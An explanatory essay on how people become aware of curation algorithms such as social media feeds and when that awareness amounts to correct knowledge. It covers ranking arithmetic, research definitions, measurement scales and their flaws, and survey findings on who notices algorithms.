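# How people become aware of algorithms, and when awareness becomes knowledge

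## What do awareness and knowledge of an algorithm mean?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns input data into an output. A curation algorithm is a program that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the results of a search, the offers in a shop or the next video to play. Large online services depend on these programs because they hold far more items than anyone could look through, but they rarely mention on the screen that a program chose the items. Some users notice anyway, while others scroll for years believing that the feed simply shows what their friends wrote.

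Researchers distinguish algorithm awareness from algorithm knowledge. Awareness means knowing that a given service uses an algorithm, while knowledge means having correct beliefs about what the algorithm uses, what it is designed to achieve and what it will do. Many people have awareness without knowledge, and understanding how a feed is produced helps explain why.

### How a feed gets its order

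A program typically builds a social media feed in five steps. It gathers perhaps a few thousand recent posts. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or react in some other way. It multiplies each predicted chance by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. Then it sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

The predictions come from other people's behaviour as much as from the user's own. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on feeds and authenticity, follows the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in describing prediction as an estimate of how similar users reacted to similar posts. The paper calls this reasoning actuarial, which is apt because an insurer prices a new driver from the records of similar drivers.

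To see what the weights do, suppose a service counts only likes and comments and uses this invented rule: score = chance of a like + 10 × chance of a comment.

| Candidate | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's post | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| A stranger's video | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 |

The stranger's video ranks above the friend's post, even though the user is three times as likely to like the friend's post, because comments have a weight of 10. If the screen has room for only a few items, the friend's post never appears. With a comment weight of w, the friend's post scores 0.30 + 0.02w and the stranger's video scores 0.10 + 0.08w, so the friend's post ranks higher only when w is below about 3.3.

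The user doesn't see this arithmetic, only a feed without the friend's posts. The feed would look the same if the friend had written nothing, so a user who doesn't know about the sorting may well conclude, mistakenly, that the friend has gone silent. In a well-known 2015 study of Facebook, which *The Ranking Effect* (2025) summarises, more than half of the 40 participants did not know about the sorting.

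The toy rule is close to a real one. X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. The description it released in May (X, 2026) sets out the same sequence, with fifteen kinds of reaction in the weighted sum. In August the company added the weights themselves. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, says that a like counts 0.5 and a reply 5, the same one-to-ten ratio as in the toy rule. Reactions that signal displeasure have negative weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty separate predictions for each post and reports that 50 posts remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

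A score of this kind measures expected reactions, which may differ from what the user wants to see. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported on a Stanford-led study, which found that X's feed counts users' outrage as interest and shows them more posts that provoke it.

### From "something selects this" to a correct prediction

People who use a feed form folk theories and mental models of it. A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works, such as "the app hides my posts when I include a link." People build folk theories from experience and hearsay, and they may be right or wrong. A mental model is a person's inner picture of a system, which they use to predict what it will do next. The two overlap, but unlike a folk theory, a mental model may never be put into words.

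There are also two kinds of knowledge. Functional knowledge is knowing how to use a system and what it will do, such as knowing that hiding a few posts from one account makes the others go away. Structural knowledge is knowing how the system works inside, which includes being able to describe candidates, predictions and weights. Many users lack even functional knowledge. *The Ranking Effect* cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was there to influence recommendations.

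Between bare awareness and full command of a system lie several rungs. The toy example can illustrate them.

| What the user knows | What the user could say about the friend's post |
|---|---|
| Something selects this | "My feed leaves out some of what my friends write." |
| It uses data about me | "My own likes and comments affect what I get, so your feed differs from mine." |
| What it aims at | "Posts rise when the service expects me to react to them." |
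| What counts for more | "A likely comment lifts a post more than a likely like." |
| What it will do | "If I start commenting on my friend's posts, they will climb." |

The first rung is awareness and the higher rungs are knowledge, and a user can be right on one rung and wrong on the next. (At a comment chance of 0.06, the friend's post would rank equal with the video, so the last speaker is right.) Dogruel (2021), in *What is Algorithm Literacy?*, quotes a 70-year-old man from interviews with German internet users. He had noticed that when he looked for a Spanish red wine online, it often turned up again a day later. That puts him on the second rung for advertising, but it is little evidence of which rung he was on for news or search.

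People can also reach one level of knowledge without the levels below it. Someone may predict a feed well from habit and have no idea how it works. Someone may also know part of how a feed works and still predict it wrongly, as X's August settings show. With the four chances from the toy example, and counting only likes and replies, X's weights give the friend's post a score of 0.25 and the stranger's video 0.45. X then multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, which lowers the video to about 0.34, still ahead. But the code also contains a bonus, described in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, that can raise the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when two people follow each other. With the bonus, the friend's post scores 0.55 and ranks first. A user who knew both basic weights exactly but not the bonus would have predicted the wrong order. Correct prediction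 is therefore a demanding test of knowledge, and it is the test at issue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026).

Researchers define these terms differently. Dogruel defines awareness as including some grasp of what the algorithm does in a service, such as sorting or filtering, and knowledge as a general understanding of the types, functions and scope of algorithms on the internet. Dogruel also uses "structural knowledge" differently, following the media scholar W. James Potter, to mean coherent, lasting knowledge rather than a collection of separate facts. A finding about "awareness" in one study may therefore count as modest knowledge under the definitions used in another.

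### The question as Hamilton and colleagues put it

*A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) made the step from awareness to knowledge a research question in its own right. The researchers began by asking guests at a party, most of whom held doctorates in fields other than computer science, and found that almost none knew Facebook filtered the news feed. "Why in the world would they do that?" asked a prize-winning professor of medicine. Even some computer science graduate students who used Facebook routinely didn't know, so technical training evidently did not guarantee awareness.

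The paper addressed four questions. How can researchers proceed without access to the algorithm? Where, when and how do users become aware of algorithms? How does perception turn into knowledge of the process? And how much does the accuracy of that knowledge matter for use?

Hamilton and colleagues proposed three kinds of study to answer these questions: survey users about what they know, reveal the hidden process to them and watch what changes, or work with them to deduce the process from its outputs. Early results from their ongoing surveys suggested that fewer than 25% of regular Facebook users knew that their feeds were curated or filtered, and that even fewer knew how to affect the curation. This figure was a reason to study awareness, but it is weak evidence of how common awareness was, because the paper gives it in a parenthesis without a sample size or the wording of the question.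 It also describes Facebook in the early 2010s.

Hamilton and colleagues modeled the third kind of study on an exercise from the 1950s. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby built a small box with two switches and two lamps and challenged students to work out how the switches controlled the lamps. Nobody could do it without opening the box, but the exercise let the students study deduction itself. Hamilton and colleagues wanted to watch Facebook users reason about the feed in the same way, whether or not their conclusions were correct.

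The background to the fourth question is a long dispute among designers over whether a good interface should be seamless, hiding its machinery, or have seams, visible hints that disclose part of an otherwise hidden automated process. Defenders of seamless design hold that users never need to know how the processing works. Their opponents answer that users who can see the seams can experiment and adapt a tool to their own purposes. Over the same decades, according to Hamilton and colleagues, researchers largely stopped judging users' mental models by their accuracy and came to judge them by their usefulness, because there are potentially endless ways to model one system.

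That is reasonable for a word processor. It works less well for a feed, because a user can be comfortable with a false belief that still does harm. A user who wrongly thinks a friend has gone silent can operate the app without trouble, but the friendship suffers, and nothing on the screen will correct the error.

### Literacy as thinking, feeling and doing

Later researchers treated awareness and knowledge as parts of algorithm literacy, a wider notion that also includes critical judgement and practical skill in dealing with algorithms. In *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?*, a review of the young field, Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2023) divided literacy into cognitive, affective and behavioural parts, roughly what people think, feel and do about algorithms. They concluded that the affective and behavioural parts most needed further research.

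*Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) sorted 169 publications by this scheme, some under more than one heading. The cognitive part appeared in 117, the affective in 79 and the behavioural in 40. Users reported feeling appreciation, unease, aversion and resignation, the sense that nothing they do will make a difference. In their behaviour, some users steer the feed towards their own goals, some go along with it even when it annoys them, and others try to trick it or switch it off where they can.

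Feelings count as part of literacy because they affect what people do, even though no feeling about an algorithm is the correct one. A user who feels resigned has little reason to look for the settings, however much they know.

Dogruel divides the field differently, into four layers: awareness and knowledge, critical evaluation, coping, and the ability to create or alter algorithms. Awareness makes the other layers possible but does not guarantee them. People who do not know that an algorithm is present are unlikely to weigh its effects, and even less likely to cope with it well.

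Research on users' "understanding" of algorithms can mislead, because a large share of it concerns what users believe, whether or not it is true. Gagrčin and colleagues found that of the 117 publications on the cognitive part, 102 examined how users reflect on algorithms and only 15 compared users' beliefs with facts. They point out that reflection does not imply factual knowledge, and an elaborate folk theory can rest on very little. Researchers have since built scales and tests to check users' beliefs against facts.

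### Why awareness does not bring knowledge with it

Hamilton and colleagues explained why users who have noticed an algorithm still find it hard to learn how it works by watching their feed. Each user gets a different feed, so comparing it with a neighbour's reveals little. Most changes in a feed come from what other people post. A new setting may take a while to show any effect, and the company may alter the program between two visits.

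*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's code lets the system keep its scored candidate posts for three minutes after a fresh request and reuse them. A user who likes ten posts about gardening and refreshes at once may therefore get much the same feed as before, and may wrongly decide that likes do nothing. What a user learns can also go out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a commentator who reads each release, reports that by early December 2026 the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown in four steps from 43.2 to 55.72.

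This obstacle is generally called opacity, which means that users cannot see how a process works. Beisbart (2026) notes that the word can cover many difficulties or name one specific problem. Research on users mostly uses the broad sense and usually follows Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*, on which Dogruel also draws. Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies and states keep their methods secret, most people lack the technical skill to read code, and programs that learn from data are complex in ways that even skilled readers cannot understand.

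Secrecy is the easiest of these to picture and the only one a company can choose to end. When X released code in January 2026, it withheld the weights, as PPC Land observed. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether a reply counted twice as much as a like or twenty times as much. In August X published most of what it had withheld, though Mick found at least one switch still missing from the public code.

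Some readers of the code X released were aware of the algorithm and had the correct figures, but lacked the skill to interpret them. The algorithm multiplies the weight of an action, −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action. The number of reports the post has already received is not part of the calculation. These readers divided one weight by the other and spread the claim that a single report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, the chance of a report is on average less than a thousandth of the chance of a like. If the chance of a like is 0.10 and that of a report is 0.0001, the first adds 0.05 to the score and the second subtracts about 0.023. X's developers had to add an explanation to the code the day after the release.

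The algorithm would be hard to understand even if everyone could read code. The weights are a short list, but the probabilities they multiply come from a large neural network that X trains on records of what users did. X wrote in May that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, so no line of code explains why a particular user should get a particular video. The people who build such systems can't always explain the results either. In a commentary printed with the paper by Hamilton and colleagues, Eric Baumer recalled a 2011 case in which Google's app store listed a sex-offender search tool as "related" to a dating app for gay men. When the researcher Mike Ananny asked how the link had come about, some of Google's engineers replied that the recommendation algorithms were too complex for them to explain it fully.

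## How can awareness and knowledge be measured?

Researchers can ask people whether they believe that Facebook sorts their feed. To count a belief about an algorithm as knowledge, researchers must also know whether it is true. This is hard to check because, for most services, nobody outside the company can say in any detail how the algorithm works.

### The missing answer key

According to Gagrčin and colleagues, secrecy, frequent changes and differences between platforms prevent even researchers from making correct statements about a particular algorithmic process. This largely explains why only 15 publications in their review checked people's beliefs against facts, while 102 studied the beliefs alone. About 57% of the 169 works used qualitative methods such as interviews, which show what people believe but don't assess whether it is correct.

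X's published code provides some of the correct answers for a test of what people know about one feed, but those answers quickly go out of date. If a test written in August 2026 had asked for the weight of a like, its answer would have been wrong by early December.

Most researchers who do test knowledge rely on undisputed facts, such as that two people can get different results for the same search. Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, instead looked for misconceptions, such as the belief that algorithms are unbiased. Both approaches require general questions, so a respondent could answer all of them correctly and still not know why a stranger's video ranks above a friend's post. Gagrčin and colleagues would accept this limitation in a baseline, which they compare to the traffic rules a learner driver must know before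 practice can teach the rest.

### A test with right and wrong answers

In *Algorithm literacy of Polish students of selected faculties in social sciences*, Iwasiński and Krawczyk (2024) wrote that they knew of only two standardised, validated instruments. One is the Algorithm Literacy Scale for Internet Users, a test by Leyla Dogruel, Philipp Masur and Sven Joeckel with 11 questions on awareness and 11 on knowledge. In the awareness part, respondents mark whether algorithms use data from sources such as smart speakers, web browsers and cell phone towers, and whether algorithms often do jobs such as recommending products or forecasting the weather. In the knowledge part, they judge statements such as "I can influence algorithms with my internet usage behavior" (true) and "Humans are never involved when algorithms are used" (false).

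The three researchers first put 46 questions to 331 German internet users in July 2019. They dropped questions that did not distinguish people who knew more from people who knew less. For instance, 97% knew that algorithms do not use our dreams as data. In October they tried 32 questions on another 1,041 people and kept 22. On average, these people correctly answered 6.2 of the 11 awareness questions and 5.1 of the 11 knowledge questions.

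A score of 6 out of 11 means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions were. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a statistical method that places people and questions on one scale and estimates ability and difficulty together from the pattern of answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is a single line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the person's ability and δ (delta) is the question's difficulty. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. When ability equals difficulty, the right-hand side is zero and the chance is 50%. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The average person in the larger German sample had an awareness score of 0.33 on this scale. That person has about an 85% chance of correctly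 answering the easiest awareness question (difficulty −1.44) and about a 28% chance on the hardest (difficulty 1.26).

The method suits a subject that keeps changing because, if the model fits, researchers can replace outdated questions and still compare scores. But the difficulty estimates come from answers already marked right or wrong, so a question with a wrong answer key will just look hard.

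True-or-false questions also reward guessing. Suppose a person knows the answers to 4 of 10 questions and tosses a coin for the other 6. On average they will get 3 of those right, for an expected score of 7. Someone who knows 8 answers knows twice as much but can expect a score of 9, only two points higher. About one time in nine, the person who knows 4 will guess at least five of the other six correctly and score 9 or 10. The Rasch formula doesn't account for guessing. It lets the chance of a right answer fall towards zero for the weakest respondents, even though they could get half the questions right on average by tossing a coin. More elaborate models set a minimum chance of a right answer to allow for guessing.

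Dogruel, Masur and Joeckel instead added an "I don't know" option to every question in the larger survey. This probably explains why the knowledge score, 5.1 out of 11, was below the 5.5 expected from random guessing. People who choose "I don't know" get no point, while people who guess get half a point per question on average. The option reduces the effect of luck, but it favours people who are more willing to guess over others who know equally little.

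The awareness half has a worse flaw, because the right answer to all 11 questions is yes. The early pool contained decoys, such as printed newspapers as a data source, but none were selected for the final version. Someone who answers "yes" or "true" to every question scores 11 out of 11 for awareness and 6 out of 11 for knowledge, which is above the German average on both. Iwasiński and Krawczyk also object to the lack of false items and want a balanced set.

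Results from the German survey suggest that the flaw may matter. Respondents saw six pictures, four of things that use algorithms and two decoys (a remote control and a journalist's interview). People with higher scores were better at identifying the four, but scores barely predicted whether people ruled out the decoys. For the remote control, higher scores were even slightly associated with the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that people were thinking of smart TVs, which do recommend programmes, but a habit of saying yes would produce the same pattern.

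Iwasiński and Krawczyk gave the test to 47 final-year students in Poland. All 47 knew that algorithms recommend products and 46 knew that they personalise advertisements, but only 12 knew that they help forecast the weather. The group's average awareness score of 62% is therefore a poor measure of what these students knew about curation algorithms, and the results for individual questions are more useful for studying feeds and shops. The weather result is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the students either shared a wrong belief or ticked "no" for whatever sounded unfamiliar.

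Eight students also found the wording unclear in a pair of statements about algorithms correcting and developing themselves. Iwasiński and Krawczyk ask what another statement, "Algorithms are able to think like human beings", is supposed to mean. The official answer is "false", which is right if the statement means that algorithms work like brains. But if it means that they can do things that intelligent people do, it is true, and that reading has become more natural since 2019.

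### What people say about their own awareness

The other instrument contains no right answers at all. Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese (2021), in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?*, introduced the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, or AMCA, and tried it out for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. Respondents read 13 statements about a platform and rate their awareness of each from 1 ("not at all aware") to 5 ("completely aware"). Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness*, give an example from each of its four parts, here in paraphrase:

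| Part of the scale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | 4 | Other people see different content on this platform than I do. |
| Automated decision-making | 3 | Algorithms need no human judgement to decide what to show me. |
| Human-algorithm interplay | 3 | What algorithms recommend to me depends on my online behaviour. |
| Ethical considerations | 3 | The recommendations can carry human prejudices and stereotypes. |

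Respondents can learn about each fact from the statement meant to measure their awareness of it. Someone who had never wondered whether other people see a different feed could read that they do, find it plausible and tick 4. *Resistance or compliance?* cites Zarouali and co-authors for a definition of awareness as the accuracy of people's perceptions, but a self-rating can't check accuracy. For this reason, Iwasiński and Krawczyk doubt that the scale is suitable for comparing groups.

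Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş tested their translation of the scale on 414 students and found a high Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. Alpha comes close to 1 when people who rate themselves highly on one statement also do so on the others. Because it measures consistency rather than accuracy, alpha could also be high among people who consistently overrate themselves.

People may well overestimate what they know. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out step by step how each one worked, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a mechanism more deeply than they do until they have to explain it. They did not study feeds, but the illusion seems likely there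 too, since people use feeds daily and rarely have to explain them. Following a subject in the news may not help. Park (2001) found that during a Michigan campaign for governor, people who consumed more news tended to have a larger gap between what they thought they knew and what they did know.

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) reports a misalignment between self-reported and objective measures of AI literacy. The German survey allows a rough comparison for algorithms. How often respondents said they had thought about algorithms and their effects correlated with tested knowledge at 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the differences in knowledge (0.36 squared). Self-rated programming skill correlated at 0.19, which accounts for less than 4%. Both are weak signs of knowledge about algorithms, though many people would rely on them. Neither question asked people to rate that knowledge directly.

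Self-ratings are still the right instrument for measuring how well informed people think they are. A user who feels well informed may never look for an explanation, regardless of how they would score on a test.

### Questions that avoid the word "algorithm"

Someone who has never used the word "algorithm" may still know that an app shows more of whatever they tap on. Indirect questions can reveal this. For example, an interviewer can ask what happens after a person watches several cooking videos, and listen for any mention of the app selecting what to show.

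A vignette measures awareness and knowledge by asking people to explain a short invented story. For example, Anna and Ben type the same job search into the same site and get different offers, and respondents are asked how that could happen. An answer such as "the site remembers what each of them clicked" shows awareness that the question did not supply, and some knowledge of how the site works. Researchers have also used vignettes with TikTok users. However, somebody has to sort the answers by fixed rules, and the story itself gives respondents a hint that something needs explaining. *Survey Questionnaires and the Measurement of Algorithmic Awareness in Social Research* favours such scenarios over direct self-ratings because awareness is too abstract for most people to judge in themselves.

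Dogruel, Masur and Joeckel gave respondents two scenarios with fixed answers. In one, a man who bought a trekking backpack online wants to stop seeing ads for trekking gear on the websites he uses. Deleting cookies, clearing the browser history and searching for other products counted as useful steps, but restarting the computer did not. In the other, a woman has watched a video by a German folk singer with autoplay on, and respondents chose whether another of the singer's videos or one by an American rapper would play next. People who scored higher on the 22 questions did better on both tasks, and knowledge predicted performance on the YouTube task slightly better than awareness did. This is the best evidence that the questions measure something of practical use. But the woman was invented, so the "right" answer was what the researchers expected YouTube to play, and it couldn't be checked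 against what YouTube actually played.

A prediction task can measure what people know about an algorithm. Respondents predict what the algorithm will do with a given input, and the researcher then runs it and compares the result with their predictions. Nobody needs to see inside the program, because its output is enough to check the predictions. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* used this method with 25 algorithms.

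Researchers can also build the feed themselves, so that they know what is in it. In *Measuring literacy in the algorithmically infused society*, Tian and Yan conducted a national survey of 645 people, then an experiment in which 43 people picked out the advertisements in simulated feeds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Tasks like these can reveal knowledge that an interview would miss, because many young people, as Gagrčin and colleagues note, cannot put into words what they intuitively grasp about algorithms.

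### Matching the instrument to the claim

| Instrument | What a good result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (AMCA) | People feel aware of filtering on this platform | Whether their beliefs are correct |
| True-or-false test (Algorithm Literacy Scale) | People know general, undisputed facts | Whether they know how their own feed ranks posts |
| Vignette with open answers | People think of automatic selection without hearing the word | Whether they would think of it while scrolling |
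| Prediction task | People can foresee what this system will do | Whether they know why it does it |

Several newer instruments measure concepts related to algorithm knowledge. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents a validated, objectively scored test of competence with AI as a whole. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) develops a cross-national scale for digital media and information literacy, which is broader still. A high score on either would be weak evidence that someone understands how a feed works.

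Researchers have also kept adding self-rating measures. Karakoç Keskin and Demirel (2025), in *Algoritmik Medya İçeriği Farkındalık Ölçeğinin (AMCA-scale) Türkçe Uyarlaması*, produced another Turkish version of AMCA and tested it for Netflix, Instagram and YouTube. *An experimental study on the mediating roles of career decision-making self-efficacy* measures students' awareness of how algorithms filter career information with just three statements, which students rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Reliability is good here too, with alphas of 0.81 or more, but a student who is confidently wrong about how a job site picks its offers would get a high score.

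## Where do people notice algorithms, and who does not?

In late 2024, 85% of UK internet users said they already knew that apps and websites tailor what they show each person, according to Ofcom's *Adult Online Knowledge and Understanding Survey 2024*. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, questioned 3,081 people aged 16 and over. The wording made it easy to say yes, because respondents first read that some sites use tools, "sometimes called algorithms", to tailor search results, news and social media, so two people on the same site see different things. They were then asked whether they had known this before that day.

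Like the AMCA statements, the question contained the fact it asked about. Few people have a reason to falsely claim ignorance, though, so the 15% figure for those who said no is more reliable, and probably a minimum. Ofcom also recruited everyone through an online panel, which tends to miss people who are rarely online.

Another question to the same people gave much lower figures. Ofcom listed reasons why companies like Google, Amazon or Facebook might collect information about their users, and respondents ticked all that they thought applied. Only 43% ticked personalising the user's experience of the site or app, and 56% ticked targeting advertising, information or other content. People often skip valid answers in a list, so these figures are probably too low, and the 85% is probably too high.

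Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) puts claimed awareness at 81% for 2023, up four points in a year. Surveys from other countries can't extend that trend backwards. *Algorithm Awareness as an Important Internet Skill* (Gruber, Hargittai and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40% of a representative Norwegian sample surveyed by Gran, Booth and Bucher (2020) felt they had no awareness of algorithms. The Norwegians rated their awareness of "algorithms", whereas the British respondents had just read a description of the practice, so the two populations could have been equally aware and still produced different results.

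### Differences between services

Ofcom's main question lumps search, news and social media together, so any comparison of services has to rely on narrower questions and on interviews.

Many people seem to notice algorithms through advertising. Bruns (2018), in *Swiss Internet Users’ Awareness of Algorithmic Systems*, reported on a conference talk by Noemi Festic, whose project interviewed about 60 Swiss internet users about politics, buying and selling, socialising and recreation. Personalised adverts were especially important in making these people aware of algorithms, and the awareness carried over from one area of life to another. This makes sense because an advert for the boots someone looked at yesterday shows them that an algorithm is at work, while they don't see the posts their feed leaves out.

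People can notice targeting and still explain it badly. Participants in Ofcom's *Adults' Media Lives 2025*, a long-running interview study, suspected that their devices might be listening to their conversations to target adverts. This suspicion shows that they were aware of targeting, but not that they knew how it worked.

Tailored prices are harder to notice because a shopper normally sees one price, with no other to compare it to. In the 2024 survey, 33% of respondents thought that companies collect data to tailor prices, compared with 56% for targeted content. The 33% is an imperfect measure of awareness, though, because it reflects what people believe about companies in general, and respondents who left the box empty may have been right about the shops they use.

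Ofcom tested search engine users by showing them a page of Google results for "walking boots" and asking why the first four links, all labelled as sponsored, were at the top. Only 51% gave payment as the sole reason, while 25% thought that the links were the most popular results and 24% that they were the most relevant. The scoring was a little strict, since Google also considers relevance when it ranks adverts, so choosing both payment and relevance was defensible. The 51% was down from 54% in 2023, while claimed awareness of tailoring rose over the same year. Among search users, 27% thought that appearing in the results made a website accurate and unbiased, up from 20% in 2018.

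The next survey found broadly similar results. *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026), an analysis for a publishers' trade body, reports that 52% of respondents correctly identified the paid results. It also reports that 89% knew companies collect their data, but only 31% could identify how.

Awareness at first seems higher among people who watch online video. In *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 18 people aged 37 to 60, six each in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany. All had university degrees, none had training in computing, and all had watched YouTube at least weekly for more than a year. The interviewers asked whether they knew that YouTube recommends videos and had them point to the recommendations on the screen. Sixteen knew, and the other two recognised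 the recommendations once the interviewers pointed them out.

Alvarado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, including the 2015 study in which 62.5% of participants were unaware of the sorting. But YouTube labels its recommendations as recommendations, which Facebook did not do with its feed, so the YouTube viewers had much less to work out, and a person can point to a labelled list without having thought about what produces it.

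Participants could name some of the things that go into YouTube's recommendation system but couldn't explain what it does with them. One said only that sharing a video "has consequences". Each participant first drew a map of everything that might influence the recommendations, and the interviewers then suggested factors from YouTube's public statements. Participants mentioned their watch and search history unprompted. They agreed that likes, comments and subscriptions matter, but only when the interviewers raised them. Nobody mentioned how long a person watches each video, which YouTube takes into account.

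### Voice assistants

A voice assistant hides selection more thoroughly than a feed does. When someone speaks to Amazon's Alexa, the device detects its wake word and sends the recording to Amazon's servers. Software there turns the speech into text, works out what the person wants, and checks thousands of functions for the best response. The person hears only one answer and doesn't see that there were other candidates, as they would on a page of search results.

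Gruber and colleagues interviewed 83 people about these devices in the summer of 2019: 28 in the United States, 22 in Germany, 13 in Bosnia, 11 in Hungary and 9 in Serbia. Without mentioning algorithms, they asked what happens when someone asks the assistant a question and how it comes up with a response. Twelve people mentioned algorithms and another seven mentioned artificial intelligence. Many of the rest used ordinary words to describe an automatic process, such as picking out keywords, searching the internet and choosing the most popular result.

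Much of this awareness came from sources other than using a voice assistant. Only 23 of the 83 said they used one, and many explained the devices by analogy with Google Search, Facebook, Amazon or YouTube. Others relied on the news, films, or what a friend or brother had told them. One woman in Hungary, who neither owned nor used an assistant, explained in detail how it answers questions and why it collects data. But an American woman whose husband used Alexa every day in their living room knew what it could do but not how it handled a request.

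People can use what they know about other services to start making sense of a new one, but they may still get it wrong. Comparing a voice assistant to a search engine helps, yet people disagreed about basic facts, such as whether the device listens all the time. Of the 83 people, 75 showed some uncertainty, with phrases like "maybe" or "I assume". People with no similar service to draw on did worst. A young woman in Bosnia thought the answers were already stored inside the device, and a German man's only association with Alexa was that somebody had apparently used one as a baby monitor at a wedding.

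### AI summaries and chatbots

More recent surveys have many figures on AI, but few on whether people notice it selecting what they see. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of 7,533 UK adults surveyed in autumn 2025 used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. According to Price, 75% came across AI-generated summaries in search.

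DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, found in its 2025/2026 survey that 97% of adults were at least aware of AI. Ofcom's 2024 figure for people who had "heard of" AI was 81%. Some of the difference may be real growth, and some may come from the different questions and samples. People can have heard of AI without knowing that a summary at the top of a search results page draws on some websites and ignores others.

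In Ofcom's interviews with a panel of 20 people, many had already noticed the AI summaries above Google's results. They mostly found the summaries helpful but differed over how much to trust them. One 31-year-old woman said she read them but didn't rely on them. She was sensibly judging the text itself, but a reader can do that without wondering what the summary left out.

### Age, gender and social position

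It would be easy to assume that awareness falls with age. In Ofcom's 2024 data, the answer depends on the question.

| What people said or knew | All | 16–24 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they already knew that sites tailor what they show | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| Ticked personalising the user's experience as a reason for collecting data | 43% | 44% | 39% |
| Ticked targeting adverts, information or other content as a reason | 56% | 43% | 65% |
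| Knew that companies use cookies to collect data | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Knew that sponsored search results were at the top only because of payment (search users) | 51% | 37% | 59% |

The oldest group was the least likely to claim awareness of tailoring, but did better than the youngest on cookies and paid results. Older people may know the commercial side of the internet better because they are more suspicious of it. Of the over-65s, 39% rejected the collection of personal data in all circumstances, compared with 8% of people aged 16 to 24. Among search users aged 16 to 24, 52% were confident that they could recognise advertising online but then got the walking boots question wrong.

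The survey probably overstates older people's lead, because about 21% of over-65s had no internet access at home, and those who answer surveys on an online panel are likely to be among the more experienced of the rest. The gap may also have narrowed since. Price reports that 52% of 16-to-24-year-olds recognised paid content in search in the 2025 survey, which would be a big jump from 37%. But Price gives the same figure for all ages, so it may be the overall result repeated.

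More men than women said they were aware of tailoring (89% to 82%). The difference was only three points for targeted content (58% to 55%), so at least part of the larger gap may reflect men's greater readiness to say they know things. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, suggests that low algorithmic literacy in Italy affects women and girls disproportionately, but this is the researchers' interpretation of how listeners talked about music platforms, which can't establish the size of a gap. Gruber and colleagues found that the people who felt able to explain voice assistants included men and women, older and younger, as did those who didn't.

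The gap by social position, unlike the age gap, runs in the same direction on both questions. Ofcom groups people by the type of work they do or used to do. In managerial and professional households, 90% said they knew about tailoring, compared with 74% in the lowest group, which covers semi-skilled and unskilled manual workers, unemployed people and those in the lowest-grade jobs. When people had to pick targeted content from the list, the gap was wider, at 62% compared with 42%. People who went online only with a smartphone were also less aware, at 75% compared with 87% for everyone else.

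Social grade and education tend to go together, but they are not the same. The interview studies reached few people with little schooling. Everyone in the YouTube study had a degree, as did just over half of those in the voice assistant study. Alvarado and colleagues suggest that their findings hold regardless of age, but 18 graduates are a narrow basis for that claim. The interview studies largely leave out the people the UK survey found least aware, so they can't explain what those people think is going on.

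### Do heavy users know more?

There is good evidence that people who do more online are more aware of algorithms. In Ofcom's survey, claimed awareness was 74% among people who did one to four of 13 listed online activities, 85% among those who did five to eight, and 95% among those who did nine or more. The gap was even larger on the list of reasons. Targeted content was ticked by 34% of the narrowest users and 70% of the broadest, and tailored prices by 21% and 45%. In the United States, Cotter and Reisdorf (2020) used a representative survey from 2017 to study what adults knew about the role of algorithms in search engines. According to Gruber and colleagues' summary, this knowledge was strongly related to both how often people searched and how many ways they used search engines.

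Neither survey shows that use produces knowledge. People who understand a service may use it more because they get more out of it, and broad users may also differ from others in schooling or work. Ofcom also counts people as broad users if they report many activities, and people who readily report activities may also readily tick reasons. This could inflate the gap between broad users and others on the list of reasons, but it is less likely to affect answers to a single question about whether people knew something.

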